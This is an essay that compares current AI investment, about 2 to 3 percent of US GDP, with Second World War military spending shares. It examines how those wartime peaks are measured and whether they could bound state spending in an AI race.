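# Wartime peak spending shares of GDP as an upper bound on state AI investment

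## The comparison between AI spending and war spending

At the peak of the Second World War, the United States spent roughly 40 percent of its national output on the military, and Germany and Japan spent 70 percent or more. In 2026, American spending on chips, data centers and power supply for AI is about 2 to 3 percent of national output. Several writers have compared the two kinds of spending, usually to show how large or small the AI boom is. The wartime peaks also suggest how much a government could spend on AI if it believed the country's survival depended on winning a race to build it.

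A country's military burden is its yearly military spending as a percentage of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. The Pentagon has requested $1.45 trillion for fiscal year 2027, according to the trade publication DefenseScoop. If Congress granted all of it, the US military burden would be a little over 4 percent. AI investment is the yearly spending of companies and governments on chips, data centers, their power supply and the development of AI systems. Dividing it by GDP makes it comparable to a military burden.

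### The inference in steps

Written out, the reasoning from war to AI goes like this:

1. In the Second World War, governments that feared for the survival of their states spent 40 percent or more of national output on the war.
2. A government could come to hold a similar fear about AI, namely that a rival who got there first could dominate or destroy the state. Such a contest is an existential race, whether or not the fear is justified.
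3. A government in an existential race would be as willing to spend on AI as wartime governments were to spend on arms.
4. A modern economy could turn over as large a share of its output to AI as the wartime economies turned over to fighting.
5. So a state could spend up to about 40 percent of GDP on AI, and no more than that.

Disputes about the wartime record are mostly about measurement. Applying that record to AI depends on two assumptions that people who make the comparison seldom state. The first is political, that fear of losing an AI race would make governments as willing to spend as fear of invasion did. The second is physical, that labor, materials and factories can move into AI as they once moved into making tanks and aircraft. Either assumption could fail while the other held. Treating the wartime peak as an upper bound also needs a separate argument, because the record shows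 that this level of spending was possible but doesn't show that a higher level was impossible.

*NSC 68*, a 1950 policy paper for the US National Security Council on the contest with the Soviet Union, applied the same reasoning to rearmament. The United States was then spending 6 to 7 percent of its national product on the military. *NSC 68* estimated that in an emergency the country could devote more than 50 percent of its resources to military purposes and foreign assistance, five to six times the current level. The Soviet Union was already putting nearly 40 percent into the military and investment together, and *NSC 68* expressed doubt that it could go much beyond 50 percent. It described the United States as limited less by its ability to produce than by "the decision on the proper allocation of resources." This estimate had a firmer basis than a similar one for AI would have, because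 the Second World War had ended only five years earlier and had involved the same kind of spending.

### Who makes the comparison, and why

In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner projected that total AI investment could pass $1 trillion a year by 2027, about 3 percent of US GDP. To show that this had precedents, he listed cases in which societies had committed as much or more. Private investors put a cumulative total of about 40 percent of British GDP into railways between 1841 and 1850. China has devoted more than 40 percent of its GDP to investment of all kinds for two decades. Wartime governments borrowed enormous fractions of GDP. These cases suggest that 3 percent would be dramatic but not unheard of, and Aschenbrenner does not claim that a state could spend a wartime share of GDP on AI.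 A later chapter, *The Project*, does describe the kind of fear that could lead a state to spend that much. He expects scientists, executives and officials to converge on the view that superintelligence is close, much as a consensus among physicists about the atomic bomb persuaded Washington to start the Manhattan Project.

In *World War AI*, Ben Hunt (2025), who writes on markets at Epsilon Theory, uses the same war for nearly the opposite purpose. He compares planned American spending on AI over four years with the cost of the Second World War in today's dollars, finds them about equal, and asks what households would have to give up. Americans in the 1940s lived with price controls and rationing, and Hunt expects a similar squeeze: more expensive consumer credit, small firms shut out of the capital market, and data centers using nearly a quarter of US electricity by 2030, up from 4.4 percent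 in 2023. He argues that the AI buildout, unlike the war, will create no net new jobs to make up for it. He also denies that the United States is in an AI arms race with China, and thinks technology companies need the public to believe that national survival is at stake. If he is right, some of the fear behind an existential race would come from the people who stand to receive the money.

Other commentators simply rank AI spending against past efforts. Tunguz (2025), a venture capitalist, placed AI infrastructure sixth among major American spending efforts, at 1.6 percent of GDP. The Second World War came first by a wide margin, and the First World War, the New Deal and the railroads also ranked above AI.

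Writers who worry about a bust tend to compare AI spending with railroad construction rather than war. Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, recalls that American railroad construction averaged about 2.5 percent of GDP through the 1870s and 1880s, and reached nearly 5 percent shortly before the crash of 1873. This comparison is useful for judging how much investors will put up before they take fright, but less so for judging how much a government could command, because railroad promoters had to find willing lenders and could not compel anyone to contribute.

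*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, assumes a budget like that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program at its peak, which is under 1 percent of GDP. It does not use total wartime spending as a benchmark either. The paper followed a November 2024 proposal by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence its top recommendation to Congress. The 40 percent figure is best treated as a hypothesis suggested by the comparison with war, since none of these writers defends it as a forecast.

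### What companies and governments spend now

The US national accounts have no line for AI. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), reviews the substitutes. One is the total capital spending of the big technology companies, but that includes things other than AI and leaves out the data centers they lease. Another is the official series for computers, which also counts ordinary office machines. A third is everything above the projected pre-boom trend, but this measure becomes less reliable as other changes accumulate.

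The broad official categories give the highest of the national-accounts figures. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) puts spending on data centers and on computers and communications equipment at about 2.5 percent of GDP, or roughly $840 billion a year. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein 2026) also gives 2.5 percent for the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 1.3 percent for 2009 to 2024, so about half of the total is what American businesses were buying before the boom. Counting only the excess over the 2015–2022 trend, Furman gets 1.3 percent of GDP in the third quarter, on track for 1.6 percent by the end of the year. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz 2026) gives 0.8 percent for the first quarter. That estimate is lower partly because it covers an earlier quarter and partly because Epoch AI, which published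 it, built its own narrower tally of data center networking gear, which the official series mixes with telephone and office networks.

Company accounts suggest a higher figure. By Klein's count, six listed firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX) were investing at an annual rate of $1 trillion in the third quarter, about 3 percent of US GDP. Some of that is spent abroad, and some is unrelated to AI. Still, if most of it is for AI, Aschenbrenner's forecast of $1 trillion a year has come true early.

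A fair estimate of AI investment in 2026 is 2 to 3 percent of GDP, including power plants and the cost of developing models, which the official series leave out. The increase over investment before the boom is better put at 1.3 percent of GDP. The share is still rising. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that projects now in the pipeline imply average investment of 3.63 percent of GDP a year over 2025–2032, more than in the American canal, railroad, electrification, highway or telecom booms. A wartime share of 40 percent would be about $13 trillion a year, some sixteen times the current 2.5 percent.

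All these percentages compare spending with the size of the economy. They do not measure a share of the country's own production, because some of the spending can go to imports. Furman assumes that American companies import three quarters of the extra equipment and construction, which is why he finds that the buildout by itself has raised US GDP by only about 0.3 percent.

Nearly all of the money spent on AI is private. Until recently, the largest technology companies could pay for their investment out of their own earnings. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that five of them will probably make more than $800 billion in capital expenditures in 2026, which would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. To fill the gap, they are turning to leases, joint ventures, private credit and bonds backed by data centers, so the new money also comes mainly from private investors.

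Washington's own AI spending is growing fast from a very low base. Dawson, Denford and Desouza track federal contracts, and their *Federal AI Spending in 2026* describes a rise from millions to billions of dollars in two years. The Defense Department accounts for most of it, and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026*, judges that the government is still experimenting. The budget requests for 2027 are more ambitious. The news site Defence Blog describes a $4.2 billion request for a new Pentagon program, Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure, which received nothing in 2025 or 2026. That money depends entirely on a separate budget bill, and even ten times the sum would be about an eighth of one percent of GDP. The Pentagon's wider "AI Arsenal" plan would pay for secure government-owned data centers, supercomputers and graphics chips, ExecutiveGov reports,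 and the Energy Department wants seven new supercomputers for its laboratories, according to FAS's *DOE’s FY27 Budget Request*. Hunt predicted in late 2025 that the government would have to put in hundreds of billions of dollars within a couple of years, far more than these requests.

Contract totals miss some public support. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* points out that the tax law of July 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of data center equipment at once. The Treasury therefore bears part of the early cost of a buildout it does not direct.

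China spends less on AI than the United States, but the state accounts for a larger share of the spending. The same White House chapter cites an estimate of $56 billion in public AI spending in 2025, about 0.3 percent of Chinese GDP. Private investment in Chinese AI companies was $9 billion in 2024, compared with $109 billion in the United States. Roeloffs, in *U.S. AI Spending to Reach 2% of GDP*, puts data center spending in China at about 0.4 percent of GDP. These estimates are uncertain and cover different kinds of spending, but neither government's AI spending is close to wartime levels.

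The split between private and public money matters for the inference because a military burden is government spending. A state trying to match a wartime military burden with AI spending would start from a fraction of one percent of GDP, and some of its early spending might just replace what companies were going to spend anyway.

### Four meanings of "upper bound"

An upper bound on spending can mean the highest share of GDP on record. For war, that is the wartime peak, which historians and statisticians can determine. This record does not constrain later governments, which may exceed it.

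It can also mean the most that an economy can devote to one purpose after feeding and housing people and maintaining its machines. This economic ceiling depends on how rich the country is, what it can import or borrow, and its slack (idle workers and factories). A country that spent 40 percent of GDP on a war had a ceiling of at least 40 percent. A richer country might manage more, because necessities take up less of its output.

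There is also a political ceiling, which is the most spending the public will accept. *NSC 68* treats this as the limit that counted for the United States, and Hunt's complaints about credit and electricity bills concern it too. This ceiling can move a lot in a short time, and it depends on what people think the money is for.

Last, the phrase can mean the most that a state can usefully spend. Beyond some point, extra money raises the price of chips and electricity instead of increasing their supply. A government can spend past this supply ceiling, but it gets little in return. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that willingness to spend already did not seem to be the binding constraint on the largest training clusters, because developers could not find sites with enough power. In 2026, Klein describes tight supplies of graphics chips and memory.

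Let E be the economic ceiling on spending, P the political ceiling and R the share of GDP that a country actually reached in a war. Since no government can spend more than its economy releases or its public tolerates, R ≤ min(E, P) for that country, year and purpose. Using R as an upper bound on AI spending assumes that R equaled the smaller of the two ceilings and that both ceilings would be the same for AI. Useful spending on AI also has to stay below the supply ceiling S, which cannot be estimated from a wartime budget made up of soldiers' pay, ships and shells. If the world's chip factories and power companies could absorb only 5 percent of US GDP next year, the amount of computing power would be the same whether the right wartime figure was 40 percent or 70.

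## How high military spending went in the Second World War, and how the shares are measured

Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, compiled the military burdens of six great powers from 1939 to 1944, shown below as percentages of national output. The Soviet figures use 1937 prices, and the rest use current prices, meaning those of the year in question.

| | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
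|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 2 | 11 | 31 | 42 | 42 |
| United Kingdom | 15 | 44 | 53 | 52 | 55 | 53 |
| Soviet Union | – | 17 | 28 | 61 | 61 | 53 |
| Germany | 23 | 40 | 52 | 64 | 70 | – |
| Japan | 22 | 22 | 27 | 33 | 43 | 76 |
| Italy | 8 | 12 | 23 | 22 | 21 | – |

Harrison has no German figure for 1944, but he thinks the share probably reached three quarters before the economy collapsed.

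Italy's military spending never passed 23 percent of GDP, about the share Germany and Japan had reached in 1939, even though Italy was fighting on its own soil by 1943. Blockade and the loss of imported fuel had more to do with this than any lack of fear. Italy's case therefore makes it hard to treat these peaks as the amount a frightened state will spend.

A high share also does not necessarily mean high spending because, as Harrison points out, a high share of a small economy is still a small amount. He estimates 1944 GDP, in 1990 prices, at $189 billion for Japan and $1,499 billion for the United States. Japan's 76 percent therefore came to about $144 billion, and the American 42 percent to about $630 billion.

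The table's rows use different denominators. Harrison divides American and German spending by gross national product (GNP), which differs from GDP only by income from abroad. For Italy and Japan he uses GDP. For Britain he uses a net measure, which subtracts the wear on machines and buildings. This makes the denominator smaller, so the British 55 percent is probably a few points too high to compare directly with the American 42 percent.

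### Why American peaks run from 37 to 54 percent

Hunt puts peak American military spending at 37 percent of GDP. Harrison (1988), in *Resource mobilization for World War II*, puts it at 54 percent of net national product. Both figures are defensible, and official statistics are enough to reproduce most of the range between them.

For 1944, the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Government consumption expenditures and gross investment* series has national defense spending at $97.3 billion. DBnomics' *Gross domestic product*, a copy of the Bureau's own series, has GDP at $224.4 billion. The military burden was therefore

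97.3 / 224.4 = 43.3 percent.

For 1943 the same calculation gives 42.7 percent. Both results are about a point above Harrison's 42, because the Bureau has revised its accounts since he wrote. Using GNP instead of GDP also gives 43.3 percent for 1944, based on the $224.8 billion in the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross National Product* series.

Switching to a net denominator does make a difference. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Net domestic product* series has $203.1 billion for 1944, and the share becomes

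97.3 / 203.1 = 47.9 percent.

This slightly overstates the true net share, because the Bureau's defense series includes depreciation of government ships, aircraft and buildings, which net domestic product excludes.

There is a good reason to prefer a net denominator for a long contest. Ono, in *Total War from the Economic Perspective*, a paper from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, divides national income Y into war spending W, ordinary consumption C and saving S:

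Y = W + C + S

Saving funds investment, and investment has to replace machines that wear out. If war spending grows at the expense of saving until investment no longer covers that wear, the capital stock shrinks, which reduces next year's income and the war spending it can support. Net product is GDP minus the output that goes into replacement. A government can divert some of that output to war for a year or two, so GDP is a reasonable base for measuring spending shares in a short emergency, but net product is a better base for a race that might last a decade.

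Valuing output at factor cost shrinks the denominator further, because it counts the incomes of workers and owners of capital but leaves out sales and excise taxes. The closest modern series, the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Net national factor income*, was $174.7 billion in 1943, which gives a share of 49.7 percent. Using older estimates, Harrison got 53 percent for 1943 and 54 percent for 1944. He notes that going from gross product at market prices to net product at factor cost removed more than a fifth of the American denominator. Dividing a burden of 42 percent by 0.79 gives 53 percent, so this change explains nearly all of the difference between his two American peaks.

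Mixing the two bases exaggerated the gap between British and American spending. Berenice Carroll's *Design for Total War*, a study of the German war economy, put Britain's military spending at 64 percent of national income by 1942 and that of the United States at no more than 42 percent in any year. Harrison found that she had divided British spending by net product at factor cost and American spending by gross product at market prices. Her British spending figures also included repayments of prewar defense loans and covered fiscal years, while her income figures covered calendar years. On a common base, Harrison puts peak spending at 57 percent for Britain and at 47 or 54 percent for the United States, depending on how aid to allies is counted.

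Estimates also differ because they use different prices. A burden at current prices measures what a country gave up at the time. A burden at constant prices values every year's military and civilian output at the prices of one chosen year, so it tracks physical quantities. Suppose a country makes 50 guns and 50 loaves of bread at one rouble each, so guns are half of its output. If the price of a gun then falls to half a rouble and the price of a loaf rises to two, the same guns are worth 25 roubles out of 125, or 20 percent.

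Mass production made Soviet weapons cheaper while food became more expensive, so the Soviet military burden at current prices was far below the 61 percent in the table. American relative prices changed much less, but the choice of base year still affects the measured share. For 1944, Harrison cites 41.9 percent of GNP at current prices and 39.9 percent at 1939 prices. His later table has 45 percent at 1958 prices.

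The Japanese figure, 76 percent of GDP in 1944, is the least certain of the high ones. Harrison had no price information to show whether it overstates or understates the real burden. Ono puts military spending that year at 80 percent of national income. He also explains that Japan paid for the war through a special account and for the routine costs of the army and navy through the general account. The two overlapped, and after 1942 the routine costs moved into the special account. Adding the accounts together therefore counts some money twice, while following only the special account makes the transfer look like new spending.

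The low American figures come from the federal budget. The U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables* list national defense outlays of $66.7 billion in fiscal 1943, $79.1 billion in fiscal 1944 and $83.0 billion in fiscal 1945. Tassava, in an economic history of the American war effort, divides these outlays by calendar-year GDP and gets 36.0 percent for 1944 and 37.2 percent for 1945. Fiscal years then ran from July to June, so the average GDP of the two calendar years that each one spans is a closer match. Using that average gives a peak of 37.0 percent in fiscal 1944. Hunt gives the same percentage but dates the peak to 1943.

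Most of the gap between 37 and 43 percent comes from what the two sets of accounts include, such as the allowance for wear. Very little comes from the difference between fiscal and calendar years. Averaging the Bureau's defense series over 1943 and 1944 to match the budget's fiscal year gives about $92 billion, which is still 43 percent of GDP, while the budget records only $79 billion. The difference in years matters much more when spending is rising. Defense outlays in the budget were about 17 percent of GDP in fiscal 1942, compared with 32 percent in the national accounts for calendar 1942.

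The *Introduction to the Historical Tables* for fiscal 2025 gives a peak of 42.7 percent of GDP in 1944, but this figure covers all federal outlays, including interest and civilian programs. It resembles the military share in the national accounts only by coincidence. Earlier editions gave higher figures for the same year. The fiscal 1992 *Historical Tables* had 45.2 percent. *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2001, Historical Tables*, from the White House budget office (OMB), had about 43.7 percent and noted that its GDP figures for years before 1960 were OMB's own estimates. The share has fallen because statisticians have raised their estimates of wartime output.

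| American military spending divided by | Peak (percent) | Year |
|---|---|---|
| GDP, using budget outlays | 37 | fiscal 1944 |
| GNP at 1939 prices | 40 | 1944 |
| GNP at current prices, older accounts | 42 | 1943–44 |
| GDP at current prices, revised accounts | 43 | 1944 |
| GNP at 1958 prices | 45 | 1944 |
| Net domestic product | 48 | 1944 |
| Net national product at factor cost | 54 | 1944 |

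Estimates of AI investment in 2026 divide spending in current dollars by GDP, and the best of them come from the national accounts. The comparable American wartime figure is 43 percent. Using 54 percent would overstate the precedent by a quarter.

### Resources used and resources financed

American tanks sent to Britain appear twice in the wartime statistics, once as US defense spending and again as British defense spending. The United States exported about $32.5 billion of goods between 1941 and 1945 under Lend-Lease, its program for supplying allies, according to Tassava. Britain received $13.8 billion of this and the Soviet Union $9.5 billion.

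Harrison dealt with the problem by calculating two shares for each country. One is the share of resources *used* in a country's own war effort, wherever they came from. The other is the share that the country *financed* from its own output, whoever ended up using it. Let M be a government's military spending, Y its net national product and N its net imports. For Britain, the Soviet Union and Germany, which all imported more than they exported,

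used = M / Y, and financed = (M − N) / Y.

The United States was a net exporter. If X is its net exports, including aid,

used = (M − X) / Y, and financed = M / Y.

In 1943, Germany's military spending equaled 76 percent of its net national product. Its net imports, most of them from conquered territory, equaled 16 percent, so Germany financed military spending equal to 60 percent of net national product from its own output. The peaks for all four countries are below, as percentages of net national product.

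| | Peak share used | Peak share financed at home |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 47 (1943–44) | 54 (1944) |
| United Kingdom | 57 (1943) | 47 (1943–44) |
| Soviet Union | 76 (1943) | 66 (1942) |
| Germany | 76 (1943) | 60 (1943) |

Britain used a larger share of its national product for the war than the United States did, but financed a smaller share from its own output. The year of the Soviet peak also depends on the measure. The Soviet Union used a slightly larger share in 1943 than in 1942, but American supplies had grown to 18 percent of its national product, so the burden on its own output fell from 66 to 58 percent. The Soviet figures for use are higher here than the 61 percent in Harrison's later table, partly because they are shares of net product and partly because the two tables draw on different estimates.

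Subtracting all net imports can understate a country's domestic military effort, because it assumes that all of them freed resources for the war, including imports the country would have bought in peacetime. In 1938, Britain's net imports were already 5 percent of national income and its military spending was 7 percent. The subtraction leaves only 2 percent financed domestically, which understates Britain's rearmament. Harrison therefore treats the lower figure for each country as a lower bound. Germany's true domestic effort in 1943 was somewhere between 60 and 76 percent of net product. Even the 60 percent includes the output of forced laborers inside Germany, which counts as German.

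The usual ratio of AI investment to GDP is a share of resources used. It is well above the share the United States supplies from its own production, because it includes imports. In 1944 the country supplied more than it used, because it was also arming its allies. If Harrison's proportions also hold for GDP, the US government spent 43 percent of GDP on the war, of which about 38 percentage points went to America's own war effort and 5 to its allies.

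Counting workers avoids the problems of prices and denominators. Harrison estimated the share of each country's working population that was in uniform or in war-related industry, such as armaments, shipbuilding, engineering and chemicals. In 1943 that share was 35 percent in the United States, 45 percent in Britain, 54 percent in the Soviet Union and 38 percent in Germany. All four figures are well below the shares of national product these countries used for the war.

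The German gap is the widest, at 38 percent of workers against 76 percent of product. Part of it comes from how industries are classified. An engineering firm that switched from civilian machines to guns was in a "war-related" industry before and after, so the switch does not show up in the count. Imports explain another part. Harrison also points to the cost of a very large army, which drew money that might have gone to equipment. The American gap arose because US arms factories needed unusually few workers for a given output.

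### How fast the shares rose and how long they lasted

Once governments committed themselves, spending rose very quickly. Harrison calculated the largest increase in each country's military burden over any two years:

| | Largest two-year rise (percentage points) | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 44 | 1940–42 |
| Japan | 43 | 1942–44 |
| United Kingdom | 38 | 1939–41 |
| United States | 31–32 | 1941–43 |
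| Germany | 29 | 1939–41 |
| Italy | 15 | 1939–41 |

The military share of American national output rose by about 1.3 percentage points a month. One month's rise at that rate equals the entire increase in AI investment over its pre-boom trend, as Furman measured it in the third quarter of 2026.

Ono compares the powers in their second year at war instead, and again finds that the Soviet Union mobilized fastest. It had reached 61 percent, compared with 44 percent for Britain, 40 percent for Germany and 32 percent for the United States. He attributes the Soviet speed to state planning.

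Planning explains at most part of the rise in the Soviet share, because output was collapsing at the same time. Falling output raises the share even if spending stays the same. By Harrison's 1998 estimates, real GDP fell by about a third between 1940 and 1942, after Germany overran much of the country. If output had stayed at its 1940 level, military spending in 1942 would have been about 40 percent of GDP instead of 61 percent. Roughly half of the 44-point rise therefore came from more military spending and half from lost output. The rise in the American share understates the growth in military spending because output grew too. Between 1941 and 1943, real US output grew by more than a quarter and real military spending grew about fivefold.

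Few countries stayed near their peaks for long. Britain did so longest, with a burden of 52 to 55 percent in every year from 1941 to 1944. The United States was above 40 percent only in 1943 and 1944. In the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis accounts, its military spending was down to 37 percent of GDP in 1945 and 12 percent in 1946, a faster change than the wartime buildup. The bureau's *Shares of gross domestic product* series, which covers all federal purchases, shows a similar fall, from 44.6 percent in 1944 to 38.3 percent in 1945 and 14.1 percent in 1946.

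The American share fell after victory, so its decline does not show how long the country could have sustained its peak. The Soviet Union offers better evidence of a limit, because Harrison judges that it could probably not have financed its 1942 share for more than a year. Steel, power, transport and food production had fallen so far behind arms production that the shortages threatened the war effort, and he thinks the burden had to fall in 1943 for the country to keep fighting. Britain also approached a limit, but avoided passing it by rationing labor and capping the size of the army. In Harrison's view, the United States never came near that point.

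Military spending in Germany and Japan never levelled off at a sustainable share of GDP. Germany's share rose every year until 1943, after which the national accounts are unreliable, and its economy collapsed in 1945. Japan's share rose from 43 percent in 1943 to 76 percent in 1944, and then its economy collapsed too. Their peaks of 70 percent or more show how much a government can extract in a last effort, when it no longer expects to need its factories afterwards. Britain's four years above 50 percent are a better guide for a state planning to outbuild a rival over several years, although other countries financed part of Britain's spending.

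### Yearly shares and cumulative totals

Comparisons between AI and war often divide several years of AI spending by a single year's GDP, because companies announce multi-year investment plans. Hunt expects the United States to spend $4 trillion to $5 trillion on AI over four years. He divides this by the 2025 GDP of $30 trillion to get "something like 15%", shortly after giving the wartime peak as 37 percent. Because the first figure covers four years of spending and the second covers one, a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that AI spending is already two fifths as large a share of GDP as military spending was at its peak in the Second World War.

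But the 15 percent is four years of spending over one year of output. Taking the middle of his range, the yearly share is

4.5 / (4 × 30) = 3.75 percent,

and a little less if GDP grows over the period. This is close to Van Nieuwerburgh's yearly average for 2025–2032.

Hunt's method divides spending over several years by a single year's GDP, which gives strange results for the war itself. He puts the war's total cost at $296 billion, or 132 percent of 1944 GDP, as if the country had spent more on the war than it produced. The proper calculation divides total spending by total GDP over the same years. In the national accounts, defense spending from 1942 to 1945 totaled $322 billion and GDP totaled $821 billion, so the average burden was 39 percent. AI spending of 3.75 percent of GDP a year is about a tenth of that.

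Comparisons in dollars can cause the same confusion. As Hunt says, $296 billion in the 1940s is worth roughly $4 trillion today after adjusting for inflation. But the American economy is now many times larger, so matching the 1942–45 effort as a share of GDP would take 39 percent of a $30 trillion GDP each year for four years, or about $47 trillion in all.

Totals for the war also cover different periods, and few writers state which. Tassava cites a cost of $304 billion. Defense outlays in the U.S. Government Printing Office tables add up to that amount only over all six fiscal years from 1941 to 1946. Dividing the total by the about four years the United States was at war would give an average of $76 billion a year instead of $51 billion.

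The British railway investment that Aschenbrenner cites as a precedent totaled 40 percent of GDP over ten years, an average of about 4 percent a year. The United States spent a similar share of GDP on its military in 1944 alone, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

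## Where the resources for war production came from

Every extra tank or aircraft used labor and materials that had to come from somewhere. A country could produce more, consume less, invest less, or get goods from abroad. The national accounts link these possibilities in one equation. For any year,

Y + N = M + C + I

Here Y is GDP, N is net imports (including aid and goods taken from conquered countries), M is military spending, C is civilian consumption and I is civilian investment. The rise in military spending between two years is therefore

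ΔM = ΔY + ΔN − ΔC − ΔI

where Δ stands for the change in each quantity. The same equation works for an AI race if M is AI investment and I is all other investment.

### How five countries met the bill

By a rough calculation from Harrison's tables of output and military burdens, growth in output covered 85 to 91 percent of the increase in American military spending between 1940 and 1944, which was more than $600 billion in 1990 dollars. In 1940, GDP was $943 billion and the military burden was 2 percent, so non-military output was 943 × 0.98 = $924 billion. By 1944, GDP had reached $1,499 billion. With a burden of 42 percent, non-military output was 1,499 × 0.58 = $869 billion, only 6 percent less than in 1940. Harrison's burden at constant prices, 45 percent, gives a fall of 11 percent.

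Britain had much less growth to draw on. Its GDP rose from $287 billion in 1939 to $361 billion in 1943, while the military share of GDP rose from 15 to 55 percent. Non-military output fell by a third, from $244 billion to $162 billion.

The table repeats the calculation for Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan, using current-price burdens for Germany and Japan but not for the Soviet Union. Amounts are in billions of 1990 dollars, except in the last column, which shows non-military output in the final year divided by the 1938 population.

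| | Change in output | Change in military spending | Change in non-military output | Non-military output per head ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1940–44 | +556 | +611 | −6% | 6,660 |
| United Kingdom, 1939–43 | +74 | +156 | −33% | 3,420 |
| Germany, 1939–43 | +42 | +210 | −57% | 1,860 |
| Soviet Union, 1940–42 | −143 | +96 | −69% | 1,020 |
| Japan, 1940–44 | −3 | +101 | −70% | 630 |

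These figures are approximate. The British burden is a share of net product, so applying it to GDP overstates military spending. The Japanese burden is at current prices and may not match real quantities. Part of the Soviet fall reflects lost territory, and the Soviet per-head figure excludes people under German occupation.

The calculation also leaves out net imports, which overstates the falls in Britain and Germany. British net imports rose from about 5 percent of national income before the war to about 10 percent in 1943. Including net imports reduces the British fall from a third to a little under a quarter, and the German fall from 57 percent to about a third.

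Civilians therefore gave up much less under the American burden of 42 percent than under the British burden of 55 percent. Most of the difference came from growth in output, and a state in an AI race would have the same advantage only if its output could grow as fast as American output did during the war.

### Idle workers and factories

In 1940, 8.1 million Americans were unemployed, or 14.6 percent of the civilian labor force, according to Tassava. By 1944, unemployment had fallen to 670,000, or 1.2 percent. Some historians put the 1940 rate at 9.5 percent because they count people on federal work programs as employed. The higher figure is more useful for understanding mobilization, since many people on those programs could move into the armed forces or war production.

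Germany had drawn on similar slack a few years earlier. In his 1988 comparison, Harrison notes that German national product grew almost three times as much as military spending between 1932 and 1938, so the country could rearm without taking resources from other uses. The Soviet Union, by contrast, was already short of labor in the late 1930s and could speed up rearmament only by cutting civilian uses, especially household consumption. Soviet factories hoarded labor and materials, but planners could not normally get at this hidden slack.

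Idle resources explain only part of American war production. Rockoff (2016), in *The U.S. Economy in WWII as a Model for Coping with Climate Change*, puts average unemployment in 1941 at 6 percent, about the level of a postwar recession, counting people on federal work programs as employed. Rockoff (1995), in *From Plowshares to Swords*, concludes that idle resources were important while the country was rearming but relatively unimportant once it was fighting.

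The timing of the buildup supports him. The military burden was only 11 percent in 1941, so about three quarters of its rise came later. Between 1941 and 1943, by the same method as in the table, military spending rose by $467 billion and total output by $305 billion. Output growth still covered about two thirds of the increase in military spending after much of the slack had gone, but non-military output now fell by 17 percent.

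Estimates of the fiscal multiplier, which is how much national income rises for each extra dollar of government spending, show the same change. The rest of the economy grows too when the multiplier is above 1, but the spending displaces some private activity when it is below 1. The economic historian Price Fishback, writing for VoxEU, reports that Gordon and Krenn estimated a multiplier of 1.8 while the United States still had high unemployment and unused capacity, and 0.88 once manufacturing reached capacity in the second half of 1941. Barro's estimate for wartime spending is about 0.6, and Brunet's is 0.3.

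American output in the table rose by 91 cents for each extra dollar of military spending, more than most of these wartime estimates. The table counts all growth after 1940, including recovery from the Depression that might have happened without the war, so it probably understates the war's cost.

Rockoff also questions whether idle factories were easier to use than busy ones. A busy factory already had managers and workers, and once government contracts removed the financial risk, it needed only new production lines. Low unemployment therefore does not rule out a fast mobilization, though it means civilians have to give up more.

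### New workers and longer hours

After 1941, more of the additional American workers came from outside the labor force than from unemployment. Tassava's employment table and Harrison's figures for the armed forces together give about 52 million people at work or in uniform in 1941 and 65.4 million in 1944, an increase of 13.4 million. Unemployment fell by 4.9 million over the same years, so the other 8.5 million were new to the labor force. Population growth would have supplied some of them anyway.

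According to Fishback, the new workers were teenagers who left school, women who had been working at home, and older people who came out of retirement. The average manufacturing week also lengthened from 38 hours in 1940 to 45 in 1944. Night shifts became more common and injury rates rose.

Countries differed in how many women they could still recruit for war work. In *The Economics of the Second World War*, edited by Broadberry and Harrison, David Edgerton rejects the old claim that Britain was better than Germany at mobilizing women. Germany employed a larger share of its women throughout the war, many of them on farms. Britain had more women left to recruit because so few worked on farms.

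The United States today is closer to Germany's position, because it has no reserve of labor like the one it had in 1940. Its unemployment rate in 2025 was a little over 4 percent. Bringing that down to the wartime low would put about another 3 percent of the labor force to work, compared with 13 percent after 1940. About 60 percent of Americans aged 16 and over have civilian jobs, while the share of civilians with jobs was 48 percent in 1940 and 58 percent in 1944, when millions more were in uniform. Americans could still work longer hours, and AI would create new slack if it put many people out of work.

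Suppose, then, that an economy at full employment grows by 2 percent a year and raises its AI investment from 2 to 40 percent of GDP in four years. If GDP starts at 100, it reaches 108.2. Everything else falls from 98 to

108.2 × 0.60 = 64.9

which is a cut of 34 percent. That is like Britain's experience before counting imports, and several times the American cut. For everything else merely to hold steady, GDP would have to grow by 13 percent a year. The United States managed about 12 percent a year from 1940 to 1944.

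If civilians in this economy accepted the same 6 to 11 percent cut as Americans did between 1940 and 1944, AI investment could reach only 15 to 19 percent of GDP. If growth rose to 5 percent a year, whether because of AI or anything else, a 40 percent share would require a cut of 26 percent instead of 34 percent. Each additional percentage point of GDP in net imports would allow the AI share to rise by one point without a further cut at home.

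The American peak of about 40 percent of GDP is poor evidence that a fully employed economy could reach the same share with as small a cut in consumption. It could still reach that share if people accepted a bigger cut, as the British did.

### Whether American living standards fell

Historians disagree about whether American consumers gave up much. Rockoff concludes that the country overcame its wartime shortages "without a major deterioration in living standards." Tassava also judges that many civilians had a stable or improving quality of life, because wages rose by about 65 percent during the war while price controls slowed inflation. He adds that conditions stagnated or worsened in some places, such as the rural Deep South.

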